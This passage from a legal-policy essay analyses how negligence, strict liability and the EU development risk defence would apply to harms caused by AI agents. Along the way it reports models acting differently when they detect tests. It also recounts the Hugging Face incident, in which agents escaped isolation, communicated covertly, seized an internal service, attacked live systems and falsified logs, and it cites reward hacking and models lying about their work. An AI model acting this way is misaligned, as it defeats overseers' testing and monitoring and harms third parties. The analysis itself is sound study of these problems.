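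Models carry some of the information needed to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, it scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That alone doesn't prove that the models act on the difference.

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often mentioned the test in their reasoning, and that misbehaviour reliably increased when researchers removed this awareness. Anthropic found a smaller effect in Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour,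 mainly going along with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's more innocent explanation that noticing a contrived situation may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. In that case, the model would be just as wary of someone who really was trying to misuse it.

An agent that recognises tests can weaken a developer's safety evidence. Suppose the agent steals no passwords in 1,000 test runs. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate in such runs is below about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If customers give the agent 10,000 similar jobs a week, that rate would be consistent with up to 30 thefts a week. Now suppose the agent recognised 800 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 200 runs are informative, so the upper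 limit rises to 1.5%, or 150 thefts a week. The plaintiff's expert could repeat all 1,000 runs and get the same perfect score, but would learn no more than the developer did.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.2 that imitate ordinary use. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute notes in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

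A low failure rate may also mean that the testers did not search well for failures. Anthropic says that differences between models in its own audits might partly arise because the testers had not found the setup most likely to make a particular model fail. A jury that hears of zero failures cannot easily tell whether the agent is safe or the testing was inadequate.

The argument over GPT-6 Astra illustrates how experts might disagree. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows its makers' intentions. Its evidence includes a test in which OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in very hard problems. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions that test and argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests even if it were not aligned. OpenAI has become more cautious. In a 9 September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),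 it says that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A jury would have to decide whether testing with these known limits was still reasonable care.

### What the Hugging Face reports established

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate investigation the same day.

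Much of what a negligence plaintiff would want is in the report by OpenAI itself, with dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a cyber test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
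| 7 July | After repairs, cyber tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of missed warnings, and California's complaint alleges something similar. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the importance of the agents' communication in early July.

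On these facts, a court could verify the alert of 27 June and the decision not to stop the test. It could question the staff who made the decision and ask what stopping for a day would have cost. That is a conventional negligence dispute that does not depend on hidden precautions, so the incident is a weaker example for strict liability than it first appears.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions on matters such as which models were involved, what they did and how they reasoned. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour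 had arisen in training.

The outsiders documented what the agents did and to whom, which would be most of a strict liability case, but they did not assess how careful OpenAI had been. The public still depends mostly on the company's own account of that. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

Even the investigators' narrower task was hard. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to rely on one of OpenAI's models to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agents had falsified some of the recorded actions as an experiment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the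 investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal of information important to their conclusions.

They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The same computing would cost the delivery company in the furniture shop example a fifth of its $2 million loss, before legal fees. Most victims also won't have a cooperative defendant or a team from METR.

### What would still be hard to judge

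OpenAI's clearest evidence of causation concerns monitoring. Before the incident, its program for scanning models' written reasoning focused on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. The company has since extended the program and claims the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim would help a plaintiff, but it has weaknesses as proof. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so a monitor built in June might have missed the behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it, and staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the company was negligent earlier, though the court may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that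 the precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

At the time of the July incident, there was little guidance on how much monitoring was enough. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It has since set targets for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and for staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A court could use these figures as a benchmark in a later case, but it would be unfair to apply them to the July incident.

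Propensity research is even harder for a court to verify. After the incident, OpenAI searched old training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings in ways nobody intended. The dated records existed before the harm, but the company had not analyzed them for these patterns. A court would have to decide how many people a careful developer would have assigned to search millions of records for such patterns when the developer did not yet know what to look for.

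OpenAI also built a test of how readily models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell to less than 1% of its former level when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The company had deliberately run its tests without many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. So although the precaution looks effective and easy to take, a court would need to know whether the extra instructions would have spoiled the measurement.

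An outsider cannot easily repeat any of this. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had shut it down and blocked access to it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it also made the most important evidence unavailable. A fuller inquiry would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR thinks that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

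The incident also suggests that deeper testing is not always a precaution. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unsanctioned message board when it let them reason for longer. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so at least a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. More testing of that kind in that environment would have increased the danger to Hugging Face. Strict liability handles this well in principle, because a developer that had to pay for harm during testing would count the payment as a cost of the test. A negligence court would have to decide both how much testing was too little and how much was too dangerous.

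### Effort shifts toward visible care

If courts reward only some precautions, developers may do less of the others than they would with no liability at all. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of how employers should pay people who do several things at once. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers will spend more time on the test and less on curiosity and clear expression, which no test measures. This happens when the tasks compete for the same time and attention, and the employer may then do better to pay a flat salary.

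Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Because it fears bad publicity, it has assigned six to documented tests and four to open-ended research on why its agents steal passwords. Courts then begin to treat a larger set of documented tests as due care. Running that set takes nine people, so the developer moves three researchers from open-ended research to testing. Each had been preventing $800,000 of expected harm a year but now prevents only $300,000, because the first six were already running the most useful tests. Expected harm rises by $1.5 million a year, even though the company's records look better.

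The developer could avoid the loss by hiring three more people. That is harder if experienced researchers are scarce or a release date limits the total amount of testing. Visible and hidden work can also support each other. A documented test that finds something strange may lead to good propensity research, and then a legal reward for the test increases both kinds of work.

The findings of the AI Agent Index fit the theory. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as a security certificate, while 25 had developers who disclosed no safety results. Providers of business agents described safety mainly in terms of compliance and data security. But customers ask for certificates and would probably do so under any liability rule, so the pattern is not evidence that negligence law caused the shift.

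Strict liability avoids this distortion because it rewards both kinds of care, but harm is a slow and noisy measure of care. A developer with a 3% yearly chance of an accident and one with a 6% chance will both probably go five years without one, and a manager who expects to leave in two may not care about the difference.

### Errors in judging care

The simple model of negligence assumes that a developer knows exactly what a court will require. Richard Craswell and John Calfee dropped this assumption in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) and found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. A careless company may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But each extra precaution lowers the chance of losing in court, which gives the company a reason to take more care than it should.

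Which effect is stronger often depends on the size of the court's error. In the table, an accident does $100 million of harm, and the developer pays all of it if a court finds its testing inadequate. The best amount for society to have spent on testing is $3 million. A court that makes small errors nearly always recognises when spending is well above or below that amount, while one that makes large errors can barely tell the two apart. Each bill includes the cost of testing, and the chance of losing in court is in brackets.

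| Spending on testing | Expected harm | Society's total, and the bill under strict liability | Bill under negligence, small errors | Bill under negligence, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $9.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m (100%) | $5.9m (54%) |
| $2m | $5.5m | $7.5m | $7.0m (90%) | $4.9m (52%) |
| $3m | $4.0m | $7.0m | $5.0m (50%) | $5.0m (50%) |
| $4m | $3.5m | $7.5m | $4.4m (10%) | $5.7m (48%) |

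If errors are small, the developer spends $4 million, because the last million cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 10%. If they are large, it spends only $2 million, because extra testing hardly changes the verdict. Under strict liability it spends $3 million. Developers have less incentive to take too much care if a careless developer pays only for the harm that better testing would have prevented. A developer that spent $2 million when the court wanted $3 million would then owe $1.5 million in expected damages instead of $5.5 million.

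Courts will probably judge access limits more accurately than the depth of testing. If so, a negligence rule could lead a developer to spend too much on access limits and too little on testing. For example, it might keep its agent off login pages altogether and never study why the agent steals passwords.

Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* lists such errors as one of three failures of Hand's test. Weil stresses that even small errors that are as likely to be too strict as too lenient can substantially distort the care people take. Errors about damages distort care less. If a court is as likely to set the delivery company's loss at $3 million as at $1 million, a strictly liable developer still expects to pay $2 million and has the same reason to prevent the theft.

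Weil would not apply strict liability everywhere, because victims' choices also affect the risk. He would keep Hand's test where the injurer and the victim had dealt with each other voluntarily, as the developer and the furniture shop did. For harm to third parties when neither side was careless, he proposes comparative causal responsibility, which is meant to give both sides a reason to reduce the risk. In a case like the delivery company's, the victim would not bear the whole loss just because the developer's testing passed as reasonable, but a court would have to work out how much the exposed server had contributed.

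## Whether due care goes beyond industry custom

A court may be able to verify a precaution and still not require it, because no other company takes it. Suppose researchers have published a training method that makes agents much less likely to use passwords the customer did not supply. Anyone can find out what the method costs and whether the developer in the furniture shop example used it. If neither the developer nor its competitors used it, the delivery company has to persuade a court that the whole industry was careless. The better its chances of succeeding, the more negligence rewards a developer for alignment work that goes beyond what comparable companies do.

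### The tugs without radios

American courts can find a whole industry careless. Hand (1932) said so in *The T.J. Hooper*, fifteen years before he set out his formula for due care. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge with its cargo. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The masters had brought their own sets, which the tugs' owner did not check. Only one towing line supplied radios to its crews.

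The tug owner's best argument was that the business had not generally adopted radio receivers. Hand answered that common practice is usually prudent but never sets the standard of prudence, since a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

That sentence went further than the case required. Hand found no custom about radios, because some tugs had them and some did not, so he could say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. He also had unusually good evidence. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had heard the morning forecast and taken shelter, which showed what prudent masters did before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. One of the two tug masters admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast,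 which was worse than the morning one.

The delivery company would have much less evidence. It could prove the cost of the new training method from published papers, but it could not point to a more careful competitor. It would also have to show that the method would have stopped this particular theft. An expert might retrain a copy of the model and run the weekend's task again many times, but that could easily cost more than the $2 million at stake.

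Judges still cite Hand for the rule that custom is evidence but not a complete defence, as a federal court in Wisconsin did in 2023. In *Hoemke v. New York Blood Center* (1990), a federal appeals court said it could hold a defendant to a higher standard than its industry's if the industry lagged. But another appeals court, in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), cited the same opinion for the warning that judges need a good reason to find that a whole trade has lagged.

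In practice, a company that falls below industry custom is more likely to be held liable than one that meets it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If a developer followed those practices, the plaintiff usually has to name a precaution that the industry overlooked and prove that it was worth taking.

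### Whether developers resemble doctors

Courts give custom more weight when they judge professionals. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a doctor or lawyer is usually liable only for departing from established practice in the field. If practitioners disagree, a professional can avoid liability by following a minority school, even one that the majority strongly opposes. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a well-known exception, Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not require the test for people under 40.

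Choi, a law professor, wants negligence law to examine the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thinks that rules aimed at the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, he would expect every developer to know the commonly used techniques, and a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its whole industry had fallen behind. But he would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research, especially if it was not yet well established in practice.

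That leaves a fairly narrow group of precautions that negligence could require before they become customary, namely those established enough for a court to expect them. Radios were in this group in 1928. Limits on which passwords an agent can reach might qualify today, because security experts understand such limits well. Most propensity research would not, since its purpose is to find out things that nobody knows.

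Choi then suggests that the professional standard may suit AI better, because practices are changing quickly and courts would struggle to define one reasonable way of working. Ramakrishnan notes that another law professor, Chinmayi Sharma, has made a similar proposal. Choi denies that this would amount to self-regulation. Experts would have to describe the industry's practices in court, which would make them better known, and a jury could still condemn obviously unacceptable conduct. He would like someone to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

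A professional standard would be worse than Hand's rule for alignment work that no competitor does, because the delivery company could not win by proving that a better method existed. It would have to show that the developer had fallen below the practice of every respectable group of developers. Custom is also a poorer guide to strangers' safety than to patients' safety. Doctors develop their customs by treating the people who bear the risk, whereas AI companies settle their practices with customers in mind, and the delivery company is not a customer.

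### The first company to adopt a better method

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that reliance on custom can punish new safety methods as well as fail to reward them. They compare the effect to a tax on innovators and a subsidy for companies that copy conventional technology. In their example, a doctor invents a way to stabilize the heads of people with back injuries. Her method permanently injures 20 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for the customary treatment, and costs the same. But doctors who keep to the custom may win every lawsuit, while those who use the new method may have to compensate all 20 injured patients.

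An AI developer could face the same problem. In the earlier example, documented testing cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 6%. Suppose the new training method also costs $2 million but cuts the chance to 4%, and that using both leaves a 3% chance. Suppose also that documented testing is the custom, and that courts clear every developer that does it and blame every developer that does not.

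| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Society's total, and the bill under strict liability | Bill under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented testing | $2m | 6% | $8m | $2m |
| New method instead | $2m | 4% | $6m | $6m |
| Both | $4m | 3% | $7m | $4m |

The new method by itself is best for society, and a strictly liable developer would choose it. Under negligence, it costs the developer the most of the three choices. The developer would pay less if the court awarded damages only for accidents that documented testing would have prevented. Those accidents account for one of the remaining 4 percentage points, so the developer would pay $3 million in total, still more than the $2 million it pays for following the custom.

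A developer can protect itself by keeping the customary tests and adding the new method, but it then spends another $2 million on care and saves nothing in damages. Most alignment research probably adds to existing tests instead of replacing them, so developers are likely to go unrewarded for using it more often than they are penalized. But if training against password theft taught some agents to hide the theft, a plaintiff could blame the developer for adding an unproven technique.

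Parchomovsky and Stein think that *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that lets juries infer carelessness from an accident, makes matters worse. A defendant that took conventional precautions can argue that the accident was not the kind that suggests negligence, but one that relied on a novel precaution may find that harder. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could have the same bias. If juries blamed the developer in 30% of cases after documented testing and in 50% after the new method, it would pay a total of $3.8 million with documented testing and $4 million with the new method. The new method is safer, but it would be cheaper only if juries blamed developers who used it less than one and a half times as often as those who used documented testing.

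Rules of evidence can also favour convention. Under the Frye rule, which some states apply, a court excludes expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus. This may make it hard for a developer to defend a new alignment method, or for a victim to argue that the developer should have used one.

The first company to take a precaution may change the standard for everyone else, because a plaintiff who sues its competitors can argue, as Hand did, that the careful company was right. Suppose five developers rely on documented testing, and one adds an easily visible precaution that costs $1 million and lowers its chance of an accident from 6% to 3%. While courts keep the old standard, the adopter spends $1 million and saves nothing in damages. If courts later require the precaution from all five, the companies together spend $5 million and prevent $15 million of expected harm. Society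 gains $10 million, but every developer is $1 million worse off than if nobody had started. The first adopter also cannot drop the precaution later without looking careless.

A company might still adopt the precaution first if it could do so more cheaply than its competitors, because a higher standard of care would then raise their costs more than its own. It might also win customers who care about safety. But competitors may be able to copy the method without paying for the research behind it.

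Parchomovsky and Stein think tort law will lead inventors to favour small changes to conventional technology over breakthroughs, though they expect substantial improvements to survive. Some inventors may finish their research and even patent the result, then decline to sell it, because liability usually begins only with use. An AI company could similarly publish a paper on a training method but leave the method out of its commercial agents.

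They propose two remedies. Courts could stop giving custom special weight and compare costs and benefits directly. A court that did this accurately would find the developer negligent for choosing documented testing over the new method, so the developer would switch. But the court would have to judge the value of unfamiliar techniques, which is what it does worst. Alternatively, courts could give innovations the same status as custom. That would cut the developer's cost for the new method in the table from $6 million to $2 million, the same as for documented testing. The developer would no longer lose by adopting the new method, but would still have no reason in liability law to prefer it.

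### What could count as custom for agents in 2026

AI developers publish a lot that a lawyer could offer as evidence of industry custom, but little of it is about how well they carry out their practices.

| Possible evidence | What it could help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | The company promised particular tests or safeguards | Whether its competitors promised the same |
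| System cards | The company tested for a particular behaviour before release | How inventive the tests were |
| Joint industry documents | Several companies accepted the same general duty | How much work the duty requires |
| State laws | A minimum of published plans and incident reports | Whether the plans were any good |

The joint documents include voluntary commitments, published by the White House in September 2023, in which leading AI companies promised to test their models for misuse and national security risks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran safety tests on each other's models. That pilot shows that developers can do such testing, but one trial by two companies does not establish a custom.

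Statutes are an awkward guide to due care because they may address a different precaution from the one at issue. Hand held that a federal law on ships' radios, which dealt with transmitters for calling for help, had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver to hear the weather. If a developer cited its compliance with a law about publishing safety plans as proof of good testing, a court could likewise find that law irrelevant. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts typically consider compliance with regulations necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. California's legislature also seems to have expected more than compliance. In its findings for SB 53, quoted by Ramakrishnan, it wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

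Safety practices differ even among the largest developers. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. OpenAI's programme for high-risk cybersecurity work relies on checking users' identities. Several developers, but not all, monitor chatbot conversations for signs of mental distress. Some spend heavily on preventing deceptive behaviour in their models, while others may not. To support the latter point, Ramakrishnan cites former OpenAI employees who criticized xAI's safety record in May 2026. The AI Agent Index found similar variation in what developers disclose.

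Differences in training are harder to see, but companies sometimes reveal them. Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 risk report that it did not then train models on extremely long or real-world tasks that might encourage them to seek power. If a competitor did use such tasks and its agent caused harm, a plaintiff could compare Anthropic to the towing line that supplied radios. The competitor would answer that Anthropic had described its current training without saying that due care required it.

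The legal effect of this disagreement depends on which standard courts choose. Mixed practice helps the victim under Hand's rule, because a court can hold the developer to the practice of the more careful companies. But if courts apply a professional standard, it helps the developer, which needs only to show that it followed one respectable approach.

Choi sees some hope of a consensus because only a small community builds the most capable models, and its members use similar methods. But he finds the existing standards vague. In its risk management framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment and acknowledges that experts lack agreed ways to measure AI risks. Even if developers converged, they could copy only the precautions they knew about. Testing for password theft could become customary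 because developers could learn of it from system cards, but companies would need to share much more for inventive testing to become customary too.

Knowledge of the dangers is spreading faster than agreement on precautions. In a METR survey that Ramakrishnan cites, developers reported that models had got around constraints, falsified checks of their own work and lied about finishing tasks. A developer will therefore find it increasingly hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable, but a plaintiff still has to say what the developer should have done about it.

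### What courts will ask about a dangerous release

Weil expects courts to ask only about established safety techniques. He is predicting what courts will do, not what the law permits them to do, so *The T.J. Hooper* does not refute him. Choi's view that reasonable developers need not use cutting-edge research supports his prediction.

Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model. The plaintiff would not have to name an alignment method that the developer had missed, because if no known method made the agent safe enough, the careful choice was to keep it off the market until one did. He believes victims of shocking behaviour can get their cases to a jury, and as early support he cites a Florida federal court's refusal in 2025 to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot user's suicide. The ruling is weak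 evidence about what juries will do, since the judge only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

If Weil is right, a developer that uses the established alignment techniques has done enough, and further alignment work saves it nothing. If Ramakrishnan is right, further work can make an otherwise careless release lawful. Suppose courts regard a release as careless when the chance of a $100 million accident is above 4%. A developer with only documented testing has a 6% chance and an expected total cost of $8 million, including $6 million in damages. If it spends another $1 million on a method that no competitor uses and lowers the chance to 3%, its total cost falls to $3 million because it no longer owes damages. It would then have no reason to pay for a further reduction to 2%, however cheap.

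A court could estimate the remaining risk of frequent small harms from the agent's record, such as 12 thefts a year among 10,000 customers. For a rare disaster, the court would again have to judge the developer's tests.

Two kinds of ruling would help settle the disagreement. Weil's prediction would look right if judges regularly ended cases before trial at the request of developers who had proved they did everything their competitors did, even when the plaintiff named a method that none of them used. Ramakrishnan's view would gain strong support if an appeals court upheld a verdict for a plaintiff who named no missing technique and won by arguing that the developer should have delayed the release. A jury verdict alone would be less informative, because juries rarely explain their reasons.

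Judges will also have to choose what to tell juries about custom. Jurors told that custom is only evidence of due care could still find that due care required new methods, but jurors told to follow professional practice mostly could not. Courts may be slow to resolve these questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment and that the rest can take years or even decades. Each state also makes its own tort law, so each prediction could prove right in some states.

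### What strict liability pays for beyond custom

Under strict liability, a developer gains from a worthwhile precaution whether or not its competitors take it. The developer pays the same damages for an accident whether it used a new method or a customary one, so it does not lose by trying a method that is safer on average. Each developer can decide whether the method suits its own agents. A negligence court that turned one company's success into a general standard might impose the method on companies for which it was a poor investment.

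Choi points out that strict liability can force a company to use what it knows about preventing harm, but only if the company knows something useful. If developers have no affordable way to make agents safer, strict liability merely penalizes releasing them.

But developers can pay to learn more. In the table above, switching from documented testing to the new method saved a strictly liable developer $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years, ignoring interest. A research project with a 20% chance of discovering such a method is worth $2 million to that developer, so it would pay for one that cost $1.5 million. Under a negligence rule tied to custom, the same discovery would save the developer nothing, and using the method in place of documented testing would increase its costs. The condition is therefore less demanding than Choi's argument suggests, because the developer needs only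 a reasonable chance of finding out how to prevent the harm.

The liability must also be strict in practice. Choi notes that product liability began as a way to compensate victims regardless of fault, but that American courts have drifted back towards reasonableness in product cases. Parchomovsky and Stein add that a manufacturer is more likely to lose a design case if it departs from industry custom. A statute that made developers strictly liable for "defective" models could therefore lead courts to rely on custom again when deciding whether a model is defective. The Rhode Island bill largely avoids this because its test does not depend on how other companies build their agents.

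## Unknown failure modes and the development risk defence

A statute can also stop short of strict liability by including a development risk defence, which excuses a company for defects that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. European product liability law has had one since 1985. The defence matters particularly for propensity research, because the purpose of that research is to find dangers that nobody has found yet.

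### Research before anyone knows the risk

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that tidies people's home computers. There is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden failure mode in which, on long jobs, it deletes family photographs to free up space. If so, the agent will cause $50 million of harm, or $500 for each of 100,000 households. A $2 million research project would reveal the problem, and a $4 million change to the training would remove it. Without the research, the developer wouldn't know what to change.

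Without research, the expected harm is $10 million. With research, the developer spends $2 million for certain and has a one in five chance of spending another $4 million. Its expected spending is $2.8 million, and no photographs disappear. A strictly liable developer compares $10 million with $2.8 million and pays for the research.

With a defence that succeeds whenever nobody could have known about the failure mode, the developer pays nothing if it stays ignorant. Research would still cost it $2.8 million on average but would save it nothing in damages, so it drops the research. The households then bear an expected loss of $10 million that the developer could have prevented for $2.8 million.

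### Which knowledge a negligence court considers

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared how liability rules affect this kind of research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report that he found strict liability leads a company to do the right amount of research and then take the right care. Under negligence, the result depends on what a court expects the company to have known.

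| Version of negligence | Bill for staying ignorant | Bill for research and any fix | Shavell's general result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping worthwhile research is itself a fault | $10m | $2.8m | Right amount of research |
| Court judges care by what worthwhile research would have shown | $10m | $2.8m | Right amount |
| Court judges care by full knowledge, whatever the research would have cost | $10m | $2.8m | Too much |
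| Court judges care by what the company actually knew | $0 | $2.8m | Too little |

The third version can produce too much research because a company that meets the standard of care does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the research costs $8 million, and the change to the training prevents only $40 million of the $50 million harm. Doing the research would cost society $10.8 million on average, including the remaining harm, compared with $10 million without it. A strictly liable developer would sensibly skip it. Under the third version of negligence, the developer goes ahead because it pays only $8.8 million if it does the research, and the households bear the rest.

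The fourth version does not always discourage research. A company judged by its actual knowledge considers the unnecessary precautions that research can save it, but ignores the harm to other people that research can prevent. In the original example, all of the benefit goes to the households. But suppose the developer could also prevent the losses, without knowing whether the failure mode exists, by blocking every deletion at a cost of $4 million in lost sales. A court would require an ignorant developer to do that, since $4 million is less than the expected harm of $10 million. Research would then save the developer money, because the developer would have to keep the block, or pay for the retraining, only if the failure mode turned out to exist. Courts could therefore encourage propensity research by requiring broad restrictions on agents whose behaviour the developer has not studied.

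The first two versions work as well as strict liability in theory, but they require a court to decide which research was worthwhile. A real judge would not know that the chance of a failure mode was 20% or that $2 million of research would have determined whether it existed. The court would also have to judge the quality of the research, which is one of the hardest precautions to verify. If a court would only sometimes blame an ignorant developer, research is worth paying for when the chance of blame exceeds 28%, since 28% of $10 million is $2.8 million.

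### Judging a product by hindsight

Courts sometimes judge a product by what people have learned since it was made, rather than by what the company should have known. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examines how this affects manufacturers' incentives. He writes that when courts decide whether a design was unreasonably dangerous, they often admit information that came from years of use and that science could not have supplied at the time of production. His main example is the asbestos cases. The law on whether to admit such information is unsettled.

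In the photograph example, a court using hindsight would know that a $4 million change would have prevented $50 million of harm, and would call the design unreasonable. An ignorant developer would then expect to pay $10 million, as it would under strict liability. The two rules differ if the change was not worth making even in hindsight. If it would have cost $60 million, the court would excuse the developer, but under strict liability the developer would still pay. A hindsight test therefore works much like the third version of negligence in the table and can encourage too much research for the same reason.

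Judging negligence with hindsight could also favour familiar designs. Suppose a developer can choose between an established training method, which is certain to cause $12 million of harm, and a new one with a 20% chance of causing $50 million. The new method is safer on average. If the developer uses it and it goes wrong, a court can see that the established method would have done less harm. But if the developer uses the established method, nobody learns whether the new one would have been harmless, so the court can't use hindsight against the developer. Strict liability avoids this bias because the developer expects to pay $10 million for the new method and $12 million for the established one.

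### The European defence

Under Article 7(e) of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. The directive let member states leave out this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain for food and medicines.

The United Kingdom worded the defence differently from the directive, letting a producer escape liability if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. In 1997, the Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), because British judges could still read the wording in line with the directive and no British ruling showed otherwise.

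But the court interpreted the defence narrowly. It depends on the most advanced knowledge that exists, regardless of what the producer knew or what safety practices its industry followed. The knowledge must also have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, contrasted an American researcher's article in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria published in a local journal in Chinese. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European producer to know about the second. He also thought that a single researcher's warning could make a danger foreseeable, even if most experts disagreed.

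This interpretation preserves much of the incentive to do research in the photograph example. If the $2 million project would have used methods from published papers, the failure mode was discoverable, even though nobody had discovered it. The defence then fails and the developer has to pay damages, so the research is worth its cost. The defence would discourage research only if finding the failure mode required a method that nobody had made public. European law therefore works like strict liability for failures that researchers could have found with accessible methods. It gives developers a reason to take even hidden precautions against those failures, but no reason to look for failures that accessible methods could not have found.

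### The new directive

Directive 2024/2853, which covers software, replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a state misses the deadline, a household there will have to sue under existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

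Unlike the delivery company, a household that loses its photographs can claim under the new directive, which covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risk defence and refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, in line with the 1997 judgment. It also extends the relevant period, so courts can consider what became discoverable after the product went on sale, while it was still under the manufacturer's control.

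Other provisions help the household prove its case. If its claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the household shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

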